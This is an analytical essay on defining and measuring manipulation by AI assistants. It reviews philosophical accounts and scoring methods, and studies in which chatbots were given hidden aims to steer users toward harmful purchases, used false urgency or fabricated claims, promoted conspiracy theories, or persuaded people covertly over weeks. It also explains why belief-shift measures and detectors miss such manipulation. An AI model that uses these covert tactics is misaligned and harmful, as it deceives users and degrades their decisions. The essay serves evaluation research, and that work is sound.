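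A system has **intent** if researchers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Under one proposed test, the system must have had other options and chosen one that was at least as good as the rest according to its own world model. In language models, that world model is hard to access.

**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers could ask users whether they were aware, but users may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

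**Harm.** One definition compares how the person fares with how she would have fared without the system's action, which requires a choice of baseline.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. Klenk's marketing expert is a problem for this argument, because she knows about the baby adverts and doesn't welcome them, yet isn't being coerced. Covertness is still worth measuring, since people can't consent to an influence they don't know about.

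### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm, which comes from how an AI influences a person, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person does as a result. If an assistant uses good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily and she then develops an eating disorder, there is outcome harm but no process harm. Manipulation causes process harm even if everything turns out well, because it damages the person's autonomy or the integrity of her thinking.

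They define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade that person's decision-making. A rationally persuasive output is likely to have the same kind of effect by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The user must also be able to understand the facts. Overwhelming the homeowner with engineering terms she doesn't understand would be manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

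The selective assistant seems to meet both definitions. It gives relevant facts but cherry-picks them, which El-Sayed and colleagues list among the techniques that contribute to harmful persuasion. They acknowledge that real conversations often mix the two and that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. It makes more sense to label individual techniques, because a single label for a whole conversation would hide this mixture.

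El-Sayed and colleagues recommend more work on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much between users. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. They also think people agree more on whether manipulative methods are wrong than on which outcomes are harmful. People may still disagree about why the methods are wrong. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so claims that an online technology reduces autonomy need evidence. If that is right, finding a manipulative technique in a transcript doesn't show how much it damaged the user's autonomy.

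### Failure, truth and accident

Suppose the homeowner realises that the fabricating assistant's figures are invented, and her credences don't move, so every divergence is zero. Noggle and Klenk would still say that the company acted manipulatively, because both define manipulation by what the manipulator tries to do. Susser and colleagues would call it a failed attempt at manipulation. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, there was no manipulation, because her response didn't benefit the system. El-Sayed and colleagues judge an output by its likely effects, so this one could still be manipulative. Their approach suits safety testing best, since the next user might believe the figures.

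Now suppose she does believe them and C really is the cheapest system. The assistant has moved her towards the truth, but her reasons are false, so it has still tricked her. A harder case is Gorin's severely depressed patient, whose doctor frames the options so that she makes the choice that fits her own considered judgment. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her but does nothing wrong. Noggle's original account has trouble with this case because the doctor isn't trying to make her fall short of any ideal. Both cases show that we can't tell whether influence was manipulative by measuring whether a belief became more accurate.

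Manipulation that nobody intended is the most important case for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases. The algorithm could end up using false deadlines even though no one at the company had thought of them. This isn't manipulation under any account that strictly requires intent, but customers have much the same complaint as if an employee had invented the deadlines.

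One way to extend the concept of manipulation is to require less of the people responsible. Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. A company that rewards its assistant for sales and never checks how it makes them could meet that description. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* favours another option, which is to ask whether the influence is accidental rather than whether anyone intended it.

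That question can be tested. Carroll and colleagues warn that, without a requirement of this kind, a definition of manipulation would include a harmful message that a system produced once by chance while exploring different behaviours in training. They describe research that identifies agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A developer could retrain the assistant in a setting where false deadlines no longer increase sales. If the assistant then stopped using them, that would be good evidence that it had used them because they worked. The test doesn't require settling whether a machine can have intentions, but it would miss a tactic that the assistant had merely copied from human salespeople.

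### What a measure would have to include

Disagreements like these have led some philosophers to doubt that a definition is possible. Shlomo Cohen raises this doubt in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the first chapter of a book in which he treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with clear examples at one end and no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that when someone calls an influence manipulative, it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. Evaluators can follow this advice by recording each relevant feature separately, alongside the person's prior and posterior beliefs.

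| Account | Type of fact | What a measure would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Method | Whether the message worked through her reasoning, around it or by impairing it |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Method and aim | Whether the sender tried to cause false beliefs, misplaced attention, or desires and emotions that don't fit |
| Pressure | Method | What it would cost her to refuse |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | The user's awareness | Whether she noticed the influence or easily could have, and which weakness it exploited |
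| Manipulation with good reasons (Gorin) | Hidden aim | What the sender hoped to gain from giving good advice, possibly much later |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | The sender's reasons | Whether the sender cared if the method revealed reasons to her |
| Kenton and colleagues | Method and benefit | Whether her response served the system's objective, and which of the three causes produced it |
| Carroll and colleagues | Incentives, intent, awareness and harm | What the training rewarded, whether the system planned the effect, what she knew and whether she was worse off |
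| El-Sayed and colleagues | Method and harm | Which techniques the output used and how they were likely to affect her decision-making, with harmful outcomes recorded separately |

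## Why the size of a belief change does not identify manipulation

It is tempting to read a high divergence as a sign of manipulation and a low one as a sign that an assistant is harmless. A short argument shows that neither inference is safe:

1. A divergence depends only on a person's credences before and after an interaction.
2. A manipulative interaction and a legitimate one can begin with the same credences and end with the same credences.
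3. Every divergence therefore gives some manipulative interactions the same value as some legitimate ones, so no divergence can separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

By definition, a divergence depends only on the two sets of credences. All four heating assistants change the homeowner's credences in the same way, so the divergence is the same for each. Yet the trickery and hidden-influence accounts count the fabricating assistant as manipulative and the complete one as legitimate.

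The argument applies to any measure calculated from the two sets of credences alone. Replacing KL divergence with total variation, a signed shift or a targeted persuasion score therefore can't help distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

The same problem arises when an honest message and a lie change beliefs by different amounts. Suppose an engineer's calculation raises the homeowner's credence in C from 0.20 to 0.95, and a lie raises another customer's from 0.20 to 0.30. The KL divergence over C and not-C is 1.34 for the calculation and 0.03 for the lie. Any threshold low enough to flag the lie would also flag the calculation.

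Manipulation should not be defined as any large change in belief, because every unexpected diagnosis from a laboratory would then count as manipulation.

### Manipulation that leaves credences unchanged

Successful manipulation can also produce a divergence of zero, for example when an assistant stops someone from changing her mind.

Suppose the homeowner has reached a credence of 0.60 in C and then reads about a test in which C kept breaking down. Without the assistant's reply, she would drop to 0.30. The assistant falsely tells her that a rival manufacturer paid for the test, so she stays at 0.60. Her credence in C is the same before and after the reply, but it is 0.30 higher than it would have been without the lie.

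An evaluator can capture this case by comparing her credence with what it would have been without the reply. The score is then the KL divergence of 0.60 from 0.30, which is 0.19. But this score doesn't identify manipulation either. If a rival really had paid for the test, a truthful assistant would have kept her at 0.60 in the same way and received the same score.

### Size as a warning sign

If manipulative conversations tend to change people's beliefs more than honest ones do, a large change would be a reason to look more closely, even though it wouldn't prove manipulation. Doctors take a patient's temperature for a similar reason, although a fever doesn't prove that she has an infection. The argument from identical credences doesn't rule out using the size of a change this way, because it shows only that some manipulative and honest conversations produce the same change in credence.

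The probability that a conversation followed by a large belief change was manipulative depends on how much more often large changes follow manipulative conversations than honest ones, and on how common manipulation is. Suppose large changes follow 60% of manipulative conversations and 40% of honest ones, a Bayes factor of 1.5, and that 1 conversation in 100 is manipulative. Among 10,000 conversations, an evaluator who flagged every large change would flag 60 manipulative conversations and 3,960 honest ones, so only about 1.5% of the flagged conversations would be manipulative.

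*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants used a 0–100 scale to give their view of a public policy, their preferred split between two investment funds or their preference between two food supplements. Most then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and the rest read cards with one-sided arguments.

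The model always had a hidden goal of moving the participant in a particular direction. With some participants, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, and with others it was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the first model had been instructed to use manipulative tactics and in 8.8% when it hadn't.

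The table shows how often people's views changed. "Switched" is the share of people who crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards argued for, among those who began on the other side. "Much surer" is the share who moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, among those who began neutral or already in agreement. Bold marks a significant difference from the model that had only a goal.

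| Topic and change | Goal and tactics | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: much surer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: much surer | **49%** | 42% | 17% |
| Health: switched | **55%** | 41% | 46% |
| Health: much surer | **59%** | 50% | 58% |

On policy, the share of responses with manipulative tactics more than tripled, but the number of people who changed their views did not differ significantly. In finance and health, three of the four differences were significant, so a changed view is evidence of manipulation there, though weak evidence. Even the largest gap, 55% against 41% for switches in health, gives a Bayes factor of only 1.35. An evaluator who was 50% confident that the model had instructions to manipulate could raise that to about 58% after seeing someone switch. The cards also made people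 much surer about health almost as often as the model using manipulative tactics did.

It isn't clear that the tactics caused the differences in finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, because that was the only topic on which they had checked the judging model.

In the policy conversations, the results also varied by tactic. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the three most common tactics, so a threshold on the size of the belief change would tend to miss the conversations that used them.

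These associations are tentative. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The judging model labeled 95% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human labels on only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult. Such errors can make real associations look weaker than they are.

The design also has no example of plainly legitimate influence. The model had a hidden goal in both conditions, and even the cards were one-sided. The study therefore compares the use of more manipulative tactics with the use of fewer, rather than manipulation with honest advice. Its outcomes record only whether people crossed a threshold, so a change from 45 to 55 can count as a switch while a larger change from 10 to 45 can't.

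### Manipulation detectors and belief shifts

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tests how manipulation relates to the size of belief change in individual conversations. Its 1,035 participants each asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and talked to it for 5 to 10 turns. Some talked to a version with a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or beneficial, such as pointing out cheaper options. Some versions also had a profile of the participant. Before and after the chat, participants rated a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

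The researchers then scored every conversation with detectors from four earlier projects, which look for lies, unethical persuasion strategies and mental manipulation, among other things. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift, and none of these was significant. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137. That rating doesn't measure manipulation, and it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how people ranked by size of shift.

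Inaccurate detectors might explain this. One came from work on film dialogue and another from work on courtroom transcripts, and either could misclassify a chat about savings. Noise in people's ratings also pushes correlations towards zero.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers gave four language models the same conversations and asked them to predict each person's final rating, the predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at about 0.4 to 0.46. So the conversations seem to contain information about how much people's ratings will change, and the manipulation detectors missed it. The comparison between the models and the detectors isn't exact, because the models predicted the direction of the shift as well as its size. They also knew each participant's first rating, which helps because someone who starts at 95 can hardly go higher.

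The models still predicted individual shifts poorly. Participants moved by an average of 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22, and the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that models systematically underestimate belief shifts. Without personal information about the participants, GPT-4o predicted an average shift of 2.0 points, DeepSeek-V3.1 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1. A developer who used predicted shifts instead of measured ones could make the same assistant look more or less influential by choosing a different model to make the predictions.

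The researchers assigned the hidden aims at random, so comparing the size of the shifts with and without a hidden aim would be a more direct test. The paper reports how predictable the shifts were in each condition, but not how large they were.

### Hidden aims and harmful choices

Manipulation may affect what people end up preferring more than how often they change their minds. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people each made three hypothetical choices, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each choice had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful, such as a fitness tracker with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

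One version of GPT-4o, the neutral agent, tried to help the user. A second had a hidden aim. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of two others and none for the best one. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Choice and agent | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
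| Financial: neutral | 31.7% | 28.3% | 60.0% |
| Financial: hidden aim | 5.3% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Financial: hidden aim and tactics | 4.4% | 59.6% | 64.0% |
| Emotional: neutral | 28.2% | 12.8% | 41.0% |
| Emotional: hidden aim | 11.7% | 42.3% | 54.0% |
| Emotional: hidden aim and tactics | 13.0% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

These figures come from the study's detailed results. The abstract gives a higher figure, 35.8%, for harmful financial changes with the neutral agent. Changes for the worse include moves from one harmful option to another.

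In the financial choices, the neutral agent changed almost as many decisions as the manipulative ones, but the direction of the changes differed greatly. In the emotional choices, the manipulative agents changed about 1.3 times as many decisions as the neutral agent, which is also only a weak sign of manipulation.

The average ratings for the emotional choices show that the size of a change can be a misleading sign of manipulation. On a ten-point scale, the neutral agent raised the rating of the best option by 1.03 points and lowered the rating of the harmful option, the manipulators' target, by 0.29. The agent with tactics lowered the best option by 0.28 and raised the harmful option by 0.62. It moved the ratings less overall than the neutral agent did, but towards the harmful option.

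The direction of the change was informative here because the researchers had written the options and knew which one was best. Someone evaluating real advice about heating or careers often won't know which option is best. The scenarios were also hypothetical. Because the neutral agent had a different goal as well as different methods, the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulating people from the effect of recommending something bad.

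In the study's financial scenarios, between 23% and 25% of people kept a harmful choice with each of the three agents. Despite these similar rates, the manipulative agents may have kept some people in a harmful choice that the neutral agent would have talked them out of, while moving an equal number from one harmful choice to another.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In the experiments so far, people came to discuss a topic the researchers had set. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it as an everyday assistant. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It had to do this in one or two sentences at a time,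 and only when the argument fit naturally into the conversation.

After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A separate group used the chatbot without the hidden persuasion, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The estimated effect on support for payments of $1,500 a month was 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 points for the open argument. The researchers could not distinguish the 1-point effect from zero.

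Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence fits the eight-week hidden campaign much better than the open conversation. A threshold on the size of the belief change would instead flag the open conversation and pass the hidden campaign.

The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so the result doesn't show that hidden methods are weaker than open ones. Four in ten people in the hidden group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When the topic came up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to stress the benefits of social media. These conversations moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a chatbot that gave both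 sides. Hidden persuasion can evidently have a larger effect when people spend time on the topic.

An effect as small as 0.034 is useless as a warning about any one person. If attitudes in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen person from the hidden group would lean further towards the chatbot's side than a randomly chosen control about 51% of the time. But Velez and colleagues point out that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

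The chatbot's messages were far more revealing than the users' attitudes. In the hidden group, 44.4% of users had at least one conversation that an automatic classifier flagged as arguing the assigned side, compared with 0.9% in the control group. The classifier was given the topic to look for, which an outside investigator might not know. Still, the difference supports the researchers' proposal that independent auditors should regularly send chatbots the same prompts and look for replies that have become more political.

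### Asking more questions

Another objection is that the same-change argument depends on measuring too few beliefs. Asking about more beliefs can distinguish some of the four assistants. For example, the question "Must I decide tonight?" distinguishes the assistant that presses the user from the others.

In the social media test, for example, answers to the question of whether social media does more good than harm for mental health moved by only 0.07 standard deviations. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19. It was still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later, when the effect on the broader question had disappeared, so a questionnaire with only the broader question would have missed the most lasting effect.

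But the result doesn't show whether the chatbot misled anyone. The balanced chatbot's instructions described the research as mixed. If that is right, people who came to doubt that scientists agree may have formed a more accurate belief. The extra question helps only when the evaluator knows the correct answer, just as an evaluator judging a claim about a deadline needs to know whether the deadline is real.

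Questions about the source can also miss a successful deception. Suppose the homeowner is 90% confident that her assistant has no financial interest in her choice. If the manufacturer of C secretly runs the assistant and she never suspects it, she will still be 90% confident afterwards. She would give the same two answers about an assistant that really is independent, so the divergence is zero whether or not the manufacturer has deceived her.

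Experiments confirm that people's views of a source are an unreliable guide to whether it is manipulating them. In Velez and colleagues' study, secret persuasion by a chatbot increased participants' sense that it was trying to persuade them by only 0.13 standard deviations, while open argument increased it by 1.55. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. Instructing the chatbot to use manipulative tactics lowered the average rating from 3.64 to 3.50 on policy, left it almost unchanged in finance, and raised it from 2.73 to 2.99 in health.

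An evaluator can learn more from users' complaints than from their silence. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, nobody who used the neutral agent said, unprompted, that it seemed to have an ulterior motive. Five of the 38 people whose agent had a hidden aim did, as did 11 of the 38 whose agent also had a list of tactics. An evaluator should take such remarks seriously, but most people in both manipulated groups made none.

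Even an unlimited questionnaire would leave some cases unresolved. Two homeowners could receive the same reply word for word, including the claim that C costs £900 a year to run, when one assistant took the figure from a test and the other made it up. If the two women start with the same beliefs and react in the same way, their credences will match on every question anyone could ask them, including what the reply said and whether they trust it. Every divergence will also match, although only one of them has been deceived by a made-up figure. More questions can't separate these two assistants as they can the four original ones, which wrote different things.

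The objection also doesn't cover manipulation through pressure, which need not leave a false belief to find. The homeowner could answer every question accurately and still have ordered C only to stop an assistant's nagging, just as the parent buys a phone to have a peaceful evening.

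## Comparing a belief change with the evidence and the truth

An evaluator judging a change of belief needs to know what the person believed before and after, and what she ought to believe. The warranted posterior is the set of credences that the relevant evidence, fairly presented, would support for her. An independent engineer might conclude from the tariffs, servicing bills and test results that credences of (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) in heating systems A, B and C are warranted. The homeowner began at (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and ended at (0.20, 0.20, 0.60), so she was right to move towards C but went too far.

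### A score that can be negative

Duersch and Catanach bring in the warranted posterior, which they call rational belief, as a third distribution, r. As in the KL divergence, they take the log of each new credence divided by the old one, but they use r as the weights:

signed score = Σ rᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where q stands for the old credences and p for the new ones.

| Cheapest system | Log of new ÷ old | Weighted by (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) | Weighted by (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) |
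|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.916 | −0.183 | −0.367 |
| B | −0.405 | −0.081 | −0.101 |
| C | 1.099 | 0.659 | 0.385 |
| Total | | **0.395** | **−0.083** |

If the evidence supports the homeowner's new credences exactly, r equals p and the score is the familiar KL divergence of 0.395. If it supports only the engineer's credences, the score is −0.083. Because ln(p/q) equals ln(r/q) minus ln(r/p), the score is also the difference between two KL divergences:

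signed score = KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖p).

The first term is the distance between the warranted credences and the old ones, and the second is the distance between the warranted credences and the new ones. With the engineer's figures, these are 0.061 and 0.144. The homeowner ended further from what the evidence supports than she began, so the score is negative.

Duersch and Catanach prove that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only measure that meets four conditions. The measure must be an average weighted by r, add up over independent questions, be zero when the belief doesn't change, and never be negative for someone who moves to r itself. Reversing a belief change reverses the sign of its score. If new evidence moves r, the scores of old conversations also change.

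A person can get a positive score even if she moved too far or not far enough. If the engineer's credences were (0.31, 0.24, 0.45), the homeowner would still have overshot, but her score would be about +0.11 because she ended closer to them than she began. Evaluators should therefore also report the remaining distance, KL(r‖p), which is zero only if she ended at r.

The remaining distance also detects lies that stop someone's beliefs from changing. In an earlier example, the assistant falsely said that a rival had paid for a damaging test, so the homeowner's credence in C stayed at 0.60 when it should have dropped to 0.30. Her signed score is zero, but her remaining distance is 0.184.

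Both figures become infinite if she rules out an answer that the evidence leaves open. Squared distances are safer for rounded questionnaire answers, and they give −0.07 for the engineer's case.

### Warranted shift and excess

For a single answer, log odds make the overshoot easier to see. The homeowner's log odds on C rose by 1.79. The warranted part, from a probability of 0.20 to the engineer's 0.35, accounts for 0.77 of that. The excess, from 0.35 to 0.60, accounts for the other 1.02. The facts justified multiplying her odds by about 2.2, and something else multiplied them by a further 2.8.

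The table shows how the split depends on what the evidence supports, using the question "C or not?".

| Warranted credence in C | Warranted part | Excess | Signed score | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.79 | −0.335 | 0.335 |
| 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.02 | −0.066 | 0.127 |
| 0.60 | 1.79 | 0 | 0.382 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 2.77 | −0.98 | 0.740 | 0.092 |

When the evidence supports 0.80, the signed score is the highest in the table, but the negative excess shows that the homeowner is now too doubtful about C. An excess in either direction is a reason to look at the conversation, but wishful thinking or a misread table can cause one as easily as manipulation can.

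### The truth in place of the evidence

When the right answer is known, an evaluator can give it all the weight in r. The signed score is then the gain in log score, which is +1.10 for the homeowner if C is cheapest and −0.92 if A is. The evaluator doesn't have to decide what the evidence supports, but this method can penalise good advice. Suppose the complete assistant gives her all the available evidence, and that evidence supports a probability of 0.60 that C is cheapest. In 40% of such cases C will not be the cheapest system, and her log score will fall even though neither she nor the assistant made a mistake.

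Luck averages out over many cases, so the score based on the truth agrees with the score based on the evidence if the warranted credences are well calibrated. Calibration here means that answers with a warranted credence of 0.60 are right 60% of the time. Known answers are therefore a good way to judge an assistant over hundreds of questions, but a poor way to judge it on one conversation.

A randomised trial can also estimate an average gain, but not an average divergence. Each person's log score depends only on their final credences and the right answer, so the difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the average effect on individuals. The same holds for scores based on the evidence, as long as the researchers fix r before they assign people to groups.

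*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports trials of this kind, scored by the share of correct answers instead of log scores. The trials randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each quiz question. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer (points) | Arguing for the wrong answer (points) |
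|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 (later study, partly different questions) | +8.3 | −17.5 |

Each persuader's good and bad effects are similar in size, but the accuracy gain separates them completely. The quiz takers also grew warier. Their agreement with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not decline significantly when it argued for right ones.

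Comparing beliefs with the truth may bring a measure only slightly closer to what people mean by deception. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), language models played roles such as a house seller and a buyer. The paper's "belief misalignment" measure is the change in the listener's distance from the truth, added up over facts such as whether the house has a garage. It correlated at 0.788 with human ratings of how deceptive the dialogues were. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction, correlated at 0.738. With only 60 rated dialogues, that gap is weak evidence that the first measure is better. The second measure probably did well because sellers and fundraisers in these scenarios had reasons to mislead, so large belief changes were often away from the truth. It should do worse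 on a mix of honest and dishonest advice.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI is better at persuading people towards the truth than away from it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and they rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

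| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

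For the first two models, the effects in the two directions did not differ significantly. If a person starts at 0.55 on a false theory and moves by the averages in the first row, the KL divergence is 0.039 if she moves towards the theory and 0.029 if she moves away. Her log score falls by 0.36 in the first case but rises by 0.24 in the second.

With the first model, large belief changes were more often towards the truth, which the average does not show. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved 7% that far. What people said they would post online also favoured the truth. After an AI argued against a theory, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After an AI argued for one, that proportion rose by about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, but neither rise was statistically significant.

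Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the fall in belief about the same. The rise shrank partly because in 15% of conversations the AI no longer argued for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it started listing facts. Belief dropped by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the AI did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as the standard model did.

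GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations without such an instruction, even though it was told to promote them and allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points.

Even so, accurate claims did not guarantee accurate beliefs. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, an AI arguing for a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments, because someone can mislead people by choosing which true facts to present. More false claims did not mean more persuasion either, since Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's but Gemini raised belief less.

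Costello and colleagues had no control group without a persuasive conversation. They cite earlier studies in which such groups barely changed, and drift could not explain large movements in opposite directions. A bigger limitation is that all participants started out unsure, so the results may not apply to firm believers or sceptics. The induced beliefs were easy to undo. In the first experiment, a second conversation that immediately corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level.

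People's ratings did not reliably show which side was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against. But across all four experiments, counting only conversations where the AI argued its assigned side, they rated the AI more highly when it argued against the theories.

### Persuasion and the accuracy of claims

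Many political questions have no true answer, so researchers can't calculate an accuracy gain for them, but they can still check whether the persuader's claims are accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, scored 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate.

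| Change to the AI | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

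The first two rows show the study's widely reported trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The most effective prompt told the AI to give many facts, but it also made the AI's claims less accurate. With the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78% under the others. In the combination of settings estimated to be most persuasive, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

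Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. An AI that makes more claims is more persuasive and also makes more mistakes. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to the persuasive effect. The last row of the table is consistent with this, but it is a weak test because telling the model to make things up barely changed how much it made up.

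A developer who trains a chatbot to change minds may therefore unintentionally make it less truthful. But a large shift in opinion is only weak evidence of whether the claims behind it were accurate, so evaluators need to check the claims directly.

### Who decides what the evidence supports

Two competent engineers could study the same heating data and disagree about r. Duersch and Catanach connect this kind of disagreement to the division between objective and subjective Bayesians. Objectivists think that everyone with the same evidence should reach the same credences, so for them a score is as well justified as the r used to calculate it. Subjectivists can calculate a score from anyone's r but must say whose r they used.

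An evaluator rarely needs an exact r. The signed score is a weighted average with r as the weights, so if two experts' credences both give a positive score, any mixture of them does too. On "C or not?", the homeowner's score is positive whenever the warranted credence in C is above about 0.39. If one engineer says 0.45 and another says 0.70, both values imply that she gained. If one says 0.35 and the other 0.60, the evaluator should report that the experts disagree about whether the assistant helped her.

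This comparison doesn't help with questions of value. An engineer's evidence can settle what a heating subsidy would cost, but not whether the council ought to provide one. Scoring only the factual beliefs leaves out much of what political persuasion changes. Scoring the opinion itself would let whoever chooses r count movement towards their own politics as learning.

The warranted credence also depends on the user's background beliefs. Suppose a neighbour has seen two C systems break down and gives C only 0.02. Evidence that takes the homeowner from 0.20 to 0.35 would take the neighbour only to about 0.04. If an evaluator used 0.35 as the warranted credence for both, an assistant that moved the neighbour to 0.35 would appear to have caused no excess change, when the excess is really 2.5 in log-odds. The log-odds version avoids this error if both people agree on how strongly the evidence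 favours C, because the warranted change is then 0.77 for both.

The evaluator and the person may disagree about how strong the evidence is, and one of them may be wrong. If the neighbour believes without reason that all heating tests are rigged, a test can't support much of a change for her. An evaluator who accepts that belief has to count an honest, successful explanation as changing her mind more than the evidence supports. But if the evaluator overrules it, the result no longer measures what the evidence supports for this person. *BASIL* (2025), which studies language models that defer too much to users, offers a compromise. It corrects a model's starting probabilities against known outcomes, then uses the model's own estimate of the strength of the evidence to work out what the model should conclude.

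Researchers can also calculate r using only a person's own numbers, by asking for her prior and for the probability of the evidence under each answer. But people depart from these calculations even when nobody is persuading them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that people's stated conclusions were typically a little too low when judging men and a little too high when judging women. The language models in the study consistently ended below their own calculated figures. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) likewise found that every model it tested moved less than Bayes' rule required, although larger models came closer. A trick could therefore move someone who updates too little to exactly the credence that the evidence supports, leaving no excess to measure. It would help to compare the excess with that of people or models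 who saw the same evidence without the persuasion.

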